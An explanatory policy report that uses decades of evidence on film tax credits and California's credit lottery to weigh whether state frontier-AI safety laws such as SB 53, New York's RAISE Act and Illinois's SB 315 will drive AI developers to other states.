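# Will state AI safety rules drive developers elsewhere? The evidence from film incentives

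## Film subsidies, runaway production and the new state AI laws

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Opponents of such laws warn that developers will leave. They argue that because an AI company can rent computers in one state and hire engineers in another, a state that regulates the company will lose jobs and tax revenue without becoming safer.

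That prediction is hard to test on AI companies because the oldest of the three laws took effect only in January 2026. Film production offers a longer record of the same threat. Film crews can work almost anywhere, and since the late 1990s governments have paid producers to shoot locally. Researchers therefore have decades of data on who applied for subsidies, who received them and where they filmed.

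In 2014 the producers of *House of Cards*, a Netflix drama filmed in Maryland, wrote to the state's governor threatening to move the show. Maryland had granted the series $26 million in tax credits over two seasons but had only $4 million left for the third, and the producers wanted $15 million. They wrote that they had delayed filming until June and would have to "set up in another state" if they didn't get enough money. In April the legislature approved $11.5 million, and the producers said they would film in Maryland. Because the state approved more money, nobody outside the company knows whether the production would have left. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises that state's legislature on fiscal matters, reprinted part of the letter in its *Overview of Motion Picture Industry and State Tax Credits* (2014) and said only that such threats are "sometimes credible".

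### How runaway production spread

A film incentive is a tax credit, rebate or grant that returns part of a production's spending in a state to the producer. Runaway production is the filming of US-market films and series away from the industry's usual base, chiefly Los Angeles, mostly to cut costs. McDonald's law review article *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2011) sorts these departures by cause. Some productions leave for a subsidy, some for cheap labour, and some because of where the story is set, as when a film about Paris shoots in Paris. Subsidies cause only the first kind, so a count of all the films that California "lost" overstates the effect of tax credits.

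From the start, the effect of subsidies on runaway production was hard to separate from that of exchange rates and wages. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, productions began going to Canada around 1997 because the exchange rate and Canadian wages made filming there cheap, and provincial governments added subsidies as those advantages faded. In *A Hollywood Exit*, a Milken Institute report, Klowden, Hamilton and Keough (2014) date the Canadian incentives themselves to 1997, and note that California's losses temporarily reversed between 2002 and 2004, when the US dollar fell.

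American states then copied Canada. Louisiana and New Mexico went first, and only a handful of states had a programme in 2002. Other states envied Louisiana's results. By McDonald's figures, production spending there rose from $3.5 million in 2002 to just over $674 million in 2010. According to Klowden and colleagues, almost every state began offering incentives in earnest in 2005, and McDonald put the number of states with incentives at more than forty by the end of 2010. California, which had the most to lose, did not offer them until 2009.

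Counts since then vary with what they include. For 2014, Klowden and colleagues give 43 states, while the Legislative Analyst's Office gives 37 that both offered an incentive and funded it. Arizona and Iowa had dropped out by then. *How Film & TV Production Incentives Have Turned Into an Arms Race* (2026), by the entertainment data company Luminate, lists 38 states and the District of Columbia, including Wisconsin, which rejoined in January 2026. The number of states has barely changed in a decade, but the sums have grown a great deal. New York's annual limit has risen from $420 million in 2014 to $800 million, and California's from $100 million to $750 million.

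California's early programme had far more applicants than money, so the state held a lottery. On the first day of the 2013 round it received 380 applications, and it gave credits to 34 projects. Researchers could trace the refused projects to see how many stayed in California with no subsidy. The share of refused projects that went elsewhere is the leave rate, the closest thing in this field to a direct measurement of a threat to leave.

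### What a film credit pays

A state's film credit applies only to qualified spending, which each state defines for itself. Nearly all states count crew wages, known as "below the line" costs, but many exclude some or all of the "above the line" fees paid to the leading actors, the writer and the director. For example, a $10 million film shot in a state with a 25 percent credit might spend $6 million on crew, sets, equipment and other purchases in the state, $3 million on the stars, writer and director, and $1 million on visual effects in another country. If the state excludes all above-the-line pay, only the $6 million qualifies, and the credit is $1.5 million, or 15 percent of the budget.

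The producer then has to turn the credit into money. A tax credit reduces a tax bill, and a company that exists to make one film usually owes the state very little. If this one owes $100,000, the value of the remaining $1.4 million depends on the form of the credit. If the credit is refundable, the state pays out whatever exceeds the tax bill. If it is transferable, the holder can sell it to another taxpayer, who will want a discount; the table assumes a price of 90 cents on the dollar. The state examples come from the Legislative Analyst's Office and describe 2014.

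| Form | Example | What the producer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable credit | New York | $100,000 off its tax and $1.4 million in cash |
| Transferable credit | Georgia | $100,000 off its tax and $1.26 million from a buyer |
| Neither | California, for studio productions | $100,000 off its tax, and more only if it or an affiliate owes further California tax |
| Cash grant at the same rate | Texas, Michigan | $1.5 million in cash |

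Klowden and colleagues describe the 2012 HBO film *Hemingway & Gellhorn*, which spent about $12.7 million in California over two months in and around San Francisco. It received $3 million from the state, a little under a quarter of that spending, and another $600,000 from San Francisco.

A higher subsidy rate elsewhere does not by itself make a producer leave. In 2014 California's rate was 20 percent for most projects, while New York and Louisiana paid 30 percent or more, but many industry experts told the Legislative Analyst's Office that California's other cost advantages made up the difference. One of these advantages is agglomeration, the benefit firms get from being near skilled workers, suppliers, investors and rivals. In 2012 half of all US jobs in film production and post-production were in Los Angeles County. Union agreements reinforced this concentration by setting more favourable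 work rules within thirty miles of a specified street corner in Los Angeles.

If the $10 million film would have shot in the state anyway, the state has spent $1.5 million without affecting where it was made. The windfall share is the proportion of subsidised projects that would have shot there without the subsidy. It can hardly have been large in Louisiana in the early years, because almost no filming took place there beforehand, a point McDonald emphasises. In California, where the industry was already based, it is the main thing to find out before calling a credit a success.

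### The AI laws

All of the AI measures target frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion.

California's legislature tried first, with Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have covered models above the computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training began and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.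 A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules. Penalties for violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

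After the veto, legislators in several states turned from liability to transparency, a shift that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes partly to the fight over SB 1047. California's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text, copied in AGORA's database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment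 of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects whistleblowers. Large developers face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model has to meet, but the state can fine a large developer for not following its own framework.

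New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's thresholds and most of its duties, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement every two years that names their owners, and they share the cost of the office that administers the law. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it does. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million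 after that. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so companies' obligations may grow after 2027.

Illinois went furthest of the three. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. The thresholds, the 72-hour deadline and the size of the penalties match New York's. The enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents and report on whether the developer substantially complied.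 The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

Because the three laws share so much of their wording, a company that complies with the strictest has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed two more bills, which set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and create a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, Xinhua reported, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian regime. On November 18 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and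 oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A forecast of who will leave has to allow for the possibility that the rules will become stricter.

### What can move, and why a company would move it

"Leaving the state" can mean that a company moves its legal home (where it is incorporated or headquartered), moves its work (for an AI developer, its staff and computing), or changes where its product is available. Keeping a product or feature out of a state or region while staying in business elsewhere is called withholding.

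Runaway production moves work and almost nothing else. *House of Cards* was filmed in Maryland for a company headquartered in Los Gatos, California, and Californians could still watch it. Film data are therefore useful for judging how readily work moves, but they are very weak evidence of whether companies would move their headquarters or withhold products from a state.

The legal trigger is the fact that brings a company under an AI law, and it determines which of the company's activities matters. It could be having an office in the state, training a model there or selling to its residents. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company that moved its engineers out but kept serving New Yorkers would still be covered. Regulatory arbitrage means changing where or how a company does something so that a stricter rule no longer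 applies, while it serves the same market. Whether a company can do this is a legal question. Mobility is a separate matter, and refers to how much of an activity moves when its cost in one place rises by a given amount. Film would be very mobile if a 10 percent rise in the cost of shooting in California sent 20 of every 100 shoots elsewhere, and nearly fixed if it sent one.

Another difference is that film subsidies pay producers to come to a state, while safety rules raise costs for developers that stay. A dollar of subsidy in one place and a dollar of cost in another look the same to a company choosing between them, which is the best reason for applying the film evidence to AI. But a producer collects the subsidy by coming to Georgia and spending money there, whereas a developer that moves there receives no payment and saves money only if its old state's law no longer applies to it.

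A film credit grows with every dollar of qualified spending, so moving half the work earns roughly half the credit. The cost of writing a safety framework or paying for an audit depends little on how many employees a company has in the state, so moving half of them out would save almost nothing. If fines are any guide, that cost is also small compared with a film credit. The credit in the example came to 15 percent of the budget, whereas a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Fines are an imperfect guide, since a company can commit more than one violation and may care far more about the disclosure or a delayed release than about the money.

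Some early American filmmakers may have moved partly to avoid fees. The industry began in New York and New Jersey, where Thomas Edison held the patents. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, many early filmmakers left for Southern California to get better filming conditions "and, perhaps, to avoid paying the fees" on those patents. Because the weather and the fees were both reasons to move, the episode doesn't show how much the fees mattered.

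## Three answers: developers will leave, they will stay, or it depends on the rule

The fullest public argument about whether a state AI law would drive developers away came in the summer of 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Companies, investors and trade associations wrote letters predicting that developers would leave, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, replied by letter. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, so nobody learned whether the companies would have left, just as nobody learned what the producers of *House of Cards* would have done.

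Most opponents said developers would leave, and most defenders said they would stay. The third answer is that it depends on how the legislature writes the law. No group campaigned for that answer, but both sides relied on it in letters.

### They will leave

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill and publicised a study of its economic effects, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The consultants concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries would shut down or move out of state. They reasoned that California has the most to lose because it dominates the industry, and that the bill would leave companies unsure of their legal exposure. A start-up could not tell, for example, whether the bill's $100 million cost threshold included data, salaries or earlier training runs. A large developer might be unable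 to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk, because researchers had already found prompts that bypassed the safeguards of several leading chatbots. The consultants expected companies that wanted to leave to prefer another state to another country, since other states already had AI clusters and moving overseas would cost more.

Encina did not estimate what share of developers would leave. It wrote that the industry was too young for the loss to be easy to quantify, and it did not separate companies that would close from companies that would move. To show what was at stake, it counted the Californian jobs in the federal industry code that covers OpenAI and Anthropic. There were 111,259 in 2023, and they paid $24.0 billion in wages. If every worker filed as single, those jobs produced about $1.86 billion in state income tax. But the code covers all research and development in the physical,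 engineering and life sciences except nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. SB 1047 would have regulated very few of the 3,496 workplaces in it.

Predicting a loss from the $1.86 billion requires an estimate of how many workers would leave. If 5 percent of those workers left, the state would lose about $93 million a year, and if half left, about $930 million. Nothing in the study supports one rate over the other. The Chamber repeated the prediction, still without a number, in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. It also repeated the study's error of describing a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when it is about 132 percent.

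Opponents gave more of their reasoning in letters, starting from the premise that AI work is portable. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, wrote one that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. It argued that the bill would spare companies outside California, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, did not say that it would leave, though Fortune (2024) reported the letter as a claim that companies would.

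The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited Tesla's move of its headquarters to Austin, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move to Houston and Apple's construction of a $1 billion campus in North Carolina as precedents. These cases show that large Californian technology companies can move offices and staff. They are weaker evidence about regulation, because the firm did not connect any of them to a particular rule, and the newspaper headline it cited for Hewlett Packard Enterprise lists saving costs and recruiting talent as the reasons.

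Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its cost and legal risk would give developers a reason to leave. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The venture capitalists' trade association, NVCA (2024), objected that developers could face liability when other people misused their models. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that most technology regulation begins when a company sells something, whereas SB 1047 would apply even to a developer that never sold its model. Before training a model, the developer would also have to build in a way to shut it down, even though it might not yet know whether the law would cover the finished model. The firm thought developers would probably build their products outside California rather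 than accept that.

Andreessen Horowitz added that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups, which spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. It argued that the law would soon reach many more companies because the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) responds that legislators had added the $100 million cost test to the computing test because computing gets cheaper over time, and a small company could otherwise meet the computing test without spending much.

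An early version of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress called this "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, a few days after Encina finished its study.

The opponents also assumed that other states would compete for the companies. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* said Texas would welcome companies driven out of California "with open arms and regulatory certainty". Competing this way costs a state less than film subsidies, since it only has to avoid passing a law. It is also easier for a rival to give up. Encina ranked Texas and New York next after California for AI job postings, and New York has since enacted a law very like California's.

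The last premise is that early losses compound. Encina called the industry "nascent" and expected AI to keep the state's capital gains revenue growing for another decade, so a company that left in 2024 would cost the state far more by 2034 than it did at first. The Chamber of Progress expected other states to "fill the void". Both were describing agglomeration in reverse, in which each company that leaves takes workers and investors with it, making the old location slightly less useful to those who remain and the new one slightly more useful to the next arrival. If so, even a low rate of departure could do lasting harm. Neither group offered evidence that a departure of the size they feared would start this process.

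### They will stay

The defenders also cited agglomeration, but thought it would keep the industry in place. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) argued that San Francisco and Silicon Valley had a "critical mass" of talent that a safety-testing rule would not disturb. He recalled that people had recently declared San Francisco finished and named Miami and Austin the new centres of technology, but said that the city had since recovered and neither had replaced it.

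Andreessen Horowitz disputed the recovery, replying that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. Both accounts can be true, because the firm's figures cover the whole technology sector. By the count that Encina used, Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's AI start-up funding in 2023. That figure comes from the opponents' own study, but it supports Wiener's view of the AI industry better than theirs.

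The defenders also held that compliance would not burden developers much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told legislators that the requirements were "not onerous", because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million and largely matched what developers already claimed to do. Wiener likewise said that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would do the safety testing. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that software companies already lacked general immunity from lawsuits. Wiener thought most, if not all, states allowed such suits. If so, a developer that moved to Texas would still face most of the same legal exposure.

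Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about the extent of developers' legal exposure. It wrote that developers usually have contracts with their users that limit what the users can sue for. The bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties that no contract could waive.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to estimate the cost of the yearly audit. A lightly traded prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could buy an audit for less than $500,000. He concluded that auditing was highly unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train the model. Two yearly audits at $500,000 each would reach 1 percent for a $100 million model, so his conclusion depends on audits being cheaper than that or models being more expensive.

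The bill could have imposed a larger cost than an audit fee. Mowshowitz accepted that it would slow a developer down in one situation, when a model was dangerous and reasonable care could not reduce the danger. The developer might then have to withhold the model or keep its weights private (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and modify). He thought this was the right result, but the developer would lose everything it expected to earn from the release. SB 53 does not set a reasonable-care standard.

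Mowshowitz reported in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have regulated, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The letter is useful evidence on cost, since Anthropic would have had to pay.

Finally, the defenders doubted that the warnings were sincere. A company loses nothing by predicting an exodus, and the prediction may change votes even if no one plans to leave. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz named a company that had decided to leave. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had repeated the claim without describing any mechanism, and he offered to bet against anyone who thought start-ups would go. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had also warned of departures. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that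 he had heard the same thing when California passed its data privacy law. "These predictions have consistently proven false," he wrote, though he gave no figures.

Elon Musk's position shows how hard it is to infer intentions from statements. Musk, who had moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joked that Musk had first left the state and then supported a bill that would hurt California. Mowshowitz replied that Musk's AI company, xAI, was still there.

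But a threat that is easy to make can still be sincere. Film producers made similar threats, and California did lose productions. To know whether AI developers mean what they say, one has to look at what they have done.

Some defenders rejected the question itself. In *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*, Gandhi (2024) denied that the debate would decide whether AI development stayed in California. His organisation, Encode Justice, co-sponsored the bill. When SB 53 passed the next year, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, as saying that "smart guardrails" speed up innovation. That is a stronger claim than the one Wiener made in 2024, and it would need its own evidence.

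### It depends on the rule

The incentive to move that Y Combinator described would exist only if the bill exempted companies outside California. Wiener called the claim that it did so false. He wrote that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, so a laboratory could escape only by giving up "the fifth largest economy in the world". Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text contained no such condition. The firm argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so the bill would not cover out-of-state developers, "allowing developers to avoid its burdens by moving out of state".

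The firm was right about the wording. In the Assembly committee's summary of the June version, a developer is a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, with no mention of California. But the omission also leaves room for Wiener's reading, since the state could claim every developer that the US Constitution allows it to reach. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, ties the liability to training a large model in California. On that reading, a developer could avoid the liability by training elsewhere. A court would have had to choose among these interpretations, but the bill was vetoed.

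Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about what SB 1047 said. Wiener thought companies would stay partly because moving would not free them from the law, while Andreessen Horowitz thought they would leave partly because it would. Both treated the law's trigger as decisive. Legislatures write different triggers, so the third answer is that each law needs its own forecast.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer employs 500 engineers in San Francisco, rents computers in Texas and sells to customers in every state, and that a California law costs it $2 million a year.

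- If the law applies to anyone who sells to Californians, moving the engineers to Austin saves nothing.
- If it applies to companies with an office in California, moving them saves $2 million a year. At $50,000 per engineer the move would cost $25 million, so it would take more than twelve years to pay for itself.
- If it applies only to models trained on computers in California, the developer is already exempt, and nobody has to move.

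If the law also stopped the developer from releasing a model worth $500 million, moving to Austin would pay for itself at once under the office trigger. Under the customer trigger, the move would still gain nothing, because the developer would have to stop selling in California to escape the law. So the defenders' point about cheap compliance matters much more when a developer can escape a law by moving than when the law applies to anyone who sells in the state.

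The example also bears on a complaint that opponents made for other reasons. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to the bill because it regulated the process of developing a model rather than the harms that came from using it. Developers have much more choice about where they develop a model than about where their customers live. A legislature that wants to regulate development therefore has to tie the duty to something the developer can't easily move out of the state, such as sales there. Otherwise the largest developers can avoid the duty by renting computers elsewhere.

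This answer is incomplete, because a law that covers any developer with customers in the state doesn't stop developers from withholding their models there. Lofgren (2024), quoted by OpenAI, warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Under Wiener's reading of the bill, a developer could not avoid it by incorporating elsewhere. Withholding a model might work for a developer willing to lose its Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had already announced they would hold back some AI products in the European Union.

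Founders may also respond to more than current law. When they choose where to start a company, they have to guess what the state will require in five years, and a customer trigger in today's law tells them little about that. Less than three weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for further oversight of frontier AI companies. Fan's *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (2026), a brief for business leaders, lists regulatory uncertainty and competition between states among the risks to California's lead, which it calls "not guaranteed". This warning is much milder than Encina's. A careful choice of trigger would also not stop founders from leaving because they misunderstood the bill or were angry about it. Even Mowshowitz, who called the idea of a start-up exodus "obvious nonsense",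 accepted that some might leave for these reasons.

### The points in dispute

The three answers conflict on five points. Film records are most relevant to how much work moves and whether losses compound, because researchers have followed individual projects and whole state industries for years. Evidence on the other three points has to come mainly from AI companies, the texts of the laws and the cost of complying with them.

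| Point in dispute | They will leave | They will stay | It depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that moves | "Substantial portions", with no figure | Little or none | Large only where moving ends the duty |
| Whether losses compound | Yes, because the industry is young and other states would build their own clusters | No, because the existing cluster holds people and draws them back | Only if a first group of companies has a reason to go |
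| How AI work differs from a film shoot | Little: engineers and rented computers can go anywhere | A great deal: the scarce people and investors are in one place | Computing moves more easily than people, so it matters which one the law follows |
| Whether moving escapes the rule | Yes, under SB 1047 as written | No, for a company that still does business in the state | The legal trigger decides |
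| How much the rule costs | Liability, delay and lawyers, worst for small companies | An audit and some paperwork for testing already promised | The cost drives a move only if moving removes it |

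## How many film projects left when California refused them a credit

California awarded its first film credits by lottery, so researchers can see what producers did when the state refused them. This helps with the question that the *House of Cards* letter left open. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's First Film Tax Credit Program* (2016) reports that, of the refused projects that producers went on to make, a third filmed in California anyway and most of the others left.

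### How the lottery worked

The California Film Commission, the state agency that ran the programme, could allot $100 million in credits each year. Independent films and television series moving to California could get credits worth 25 percent of their qualified spending instead of the usual 20. The rules required the Commission to serve applicants in order of arrival, but after the first year most producers applied on the opening day, so it drew lots to decide which applications to open first. It went through them in that order until the credits ran out and put the remaining applicants on a waiting list.

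To learn what a subsidised film's producers would have done without the subsidy, a researcher needs to compare them with producers of similar films that got none. Films whose producers never applied may differ in budget, story or schedule, a problem that spoils many studies of subsidies. When a lottery decides who gets the subsidy, winners and losers should be much alike, so the losers' choices show what the winners would probably have done without the money.

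The draw only partly decided which projects received a credit. A television series that had won a credit once had priority in later years, and by the last draw, in April 2015, returning series had taken about $80 million of the $100 million. About 35 percent of projects withdrew after the Commission allotted them a credit, for reasons such as trouble licensing a script or a clash in an actor's schedule, and some of those went ahead without it. The Commission then offered the freed money to projects on the waiting list, many of which had already started filming. The Legislative Analyst's Office called the result an "imperfect natural experiment".

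### Where the refused projects went

The Office used applications from 2011, 2012 and 2013, the years with the best data. The Film Commission had some information on what happened to projects that got no credit, and the Office filled gaps using the Internet Movie Database and the trade paper *Variety*. It found that 199 of these projects were eventually made.

| Where the project filmed | Projects | Share |
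|---|---|---|
| Another US state (Georgia 18, Louisiana 13, New York 10, the rest 33) | 74 | 37% |
| California | 66 | 33% |
| Canada (20 of them in British Columbia) | 28 | 14% |
| Further afield | 13 | 7% |
| Not known | 18 | 9% |

Of the 199 projects, 115 are known to have left California and 18 have no known location. The share that left is 58 percent if all 18 stayed and 67 percent if all 18 left. Excluding those 18 gives 115 out of 181, or 64 percent, and with so few projects, chance alone could shift that figure by about seven points in either direction.

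British Columbia took more of the 115 than any single American state did.

The share of refused projects that left California reflects a particular difference in price. Completed projects in the programme received $447 million in credits and spent about $3.7 billion in California, so a credit was worth about 12 percent of a typical project's spending there. Producers who were refused a credit had to pay full price to stay, while New York and Louisiana were offering 30 percent or more of qualified spending. The difference was probably more than a tenth of the budget, and a smaller difference would presumably have moved fewer projects.

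### Which projects left

To see how the answer varied, the Office fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a project's characteristics. The model predicted that, without a credit, about half of independent feature films and about 87 percent of independent television movies would have left California.

Studio features and television series were also more likely than independent features to follow the incentives, and they were much bigger. A studio feature in the programme spent an average of about $35 million in California and a season of television about $30 million, compared with $6 million for an independent feature. As a result, projects that would have filmed in California anyway made up about a third of those that received credits but only about a quarter of the spending.

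Budget did not fully explain which projects left. Independent television movies spent about $2 million each, less than any other common type in the programme, yet they were the most likely to leave. The legislature, advised by the industry, had aimed the programme at television movies and basic-cable series because lower costs elsewhere could draw them away. The Office's results supported that judgement.

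### How much spending the credit brought in

To estimate what California's film credits achieved, the Legislative Analyst's Office started with the total spending of the subsidised projects and made three corrections, because that total alone does not measure the credits' effect.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending in California by all projects with credits | 6.1 |
| Less writing and editing that would have stayed in California | −0.5 |
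| Less spending by projects that would have filmed there anyway | −1.5 |
| Plus spending by projects that the credit helped to get made | +0.4 |
| New spending caused by the credit | 4.5 |

The $6.1 billion covers the whole $800 million programme. About $3.7 billion came from finished projects, and the rest is an estimate for projects still in production or on the waiting list. The analysts reduced the forecasts from the producers of those unfinished projects, because finished projects had usually spent less than their applications predicted.

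The first deduction accounts for work that can stay in California when a shoot leaves. Film Commission staff told the analysts that most scriptwriting, and perhaps half of editing and other post-production, might have happened in California wherever the project was filmed. The analysts did not measure this work, so the deduction, about 8 percent of the total, is rough. A project counted as having left in the table of 199 may have kept some of its writers and editors in Los Angeles.

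For the second deduction, the analysts multiplied the spending of each project type by the model's probability that such a project would have stayed. This is the best supported of the three corrections because it is based on what refused projects did.

The evidence for the additional $0.4 billion is much weaker. Projects that won a credit at the initial allocation were about 5 percent more likely to be made, in California or elsewhere, than projects that started on the waiting list. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, and the Office cautioned that the true effect could be zero or negative. Without the $0.4 billion, new spending falls to $4.1 billion. With or without it, between two thirds and three quarters of the spending by credited projects was new to California.

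Even that is production spending, not growth in the whole economy, because a subsidised film may hire electricians or rent a sound stage that another film would have used.

### How far the leave rate can be trusted

The 199 projects came only from the types of production eligible for the programme. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a feature had to cost between $1 million and $75 million, which excluded the largest blockbusters, and a new series had to be an hour long and made for basic cable. A series already filming in Los Angeles for a broadcast network did not fit any of the categories. The legislature had chosen types of production that it thought likely to leave, so the leave rate of 58 to 67 percent among these projects is little evidence of how often other types would leave.

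Producers then chose whether to apply. An application required a script, a production schedule and proof that most of the financing was in place, so applicants were serious about filming and at least willing to do most of it in California. Producers already committed to Georgia had little reason to apply, but those who planned to stay in Los Angeles regardless had good reason to, since they could get the same credit. The applicants were therefore a mix of producers who would stay anyway and producers who might leave, but they were probably more mobile than the industry as a whole.

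Withdrawals add a different bias. The 199 projects appear to include some that won a credit, gave it up and filmed without one. If one of these went to Louisiana, it didn't leave because California refused it a credit, so counting it as a departure overstates the effect of refusal.

*Ready for a Close-Up* (Workman 2021), a second study of the lottery, compares projects that won an offer with those that did not. It found that 19 percent of films would have filmed in California without an incentive and that an offer raised the probability by 16 percentage points. So about 35 of every 100 films with an offer filmed in California, and on the simplest reading 19 of those 35 would have filmed there anyway. That implies a windfall share of more than half, compared with the Legislative Analyst's Office's estimate of a third.

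Workman's 19 percent may be lower than the Office's 33 percent because the two have different denominators. The Office counted only projects that got made. If Workman also counted those that did not, and if about four in ten refused projects never got made, then a third of the projects that got made would be about a fifth of all refused projects.

### The Film Commission's counts

The Film Commission's own figures have varied widely. Its earlier count, covering four years of the lottery programme, found that 84 percent of refused projects filmed in other states and countries, according to TheWrap's *84 Percent of Projects Denied California Tax Credits Film Elsewhere*. The Office's range for a largely overlapping period is about 20 points lower. Some of the gap may come from the extra searching the Office's analysts did, since small films that stayed in Los Angeles are easy to miss.

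In 2015 California more than tripled the programme to $330 million a year and stopped allocating credits by lottery. The California Film Commission instead ranked applicants by a "jobs ratio", which favoured projects that would create the most jobs. Its *Progress Report 2020* (2020) tracked the projects refused under this system between 2015 and 2020. It found that 157 of the 312 (50 percent) had left the state, taking 67 percent of the group's spending with them.

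These figures are less useful than the lottery's for measuring the effect of a credit, because the refused projects had scored worse than the successful ones and so don't show what the successful ones would have done without a credit. The count is also uncertain. According to the same report, 290 refused projects stayed in California. If 157 left and 290 stayed, the leave rate is 35 percent, and the Commission does not reconcile the two totals. It received 1,383 applications in those years and approved 238, so it lost track of many refused projects unless many of the applications were repeats.

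The spending figures show more clearly which kinds of project left.

| Refused projects, 2015–2020 | Spent in California ($ million) | Spent elsewhere ($ million) | Share spent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio feature films | 536 | 1,798 | 77% |
| Television series that might have moved to California | 0 | 639 | 100% |
| New television series | 603 | 738 | 55% |
| Independent films | 659 | 703 | 52% |
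| Pilots | 81 | 13 | 14% |

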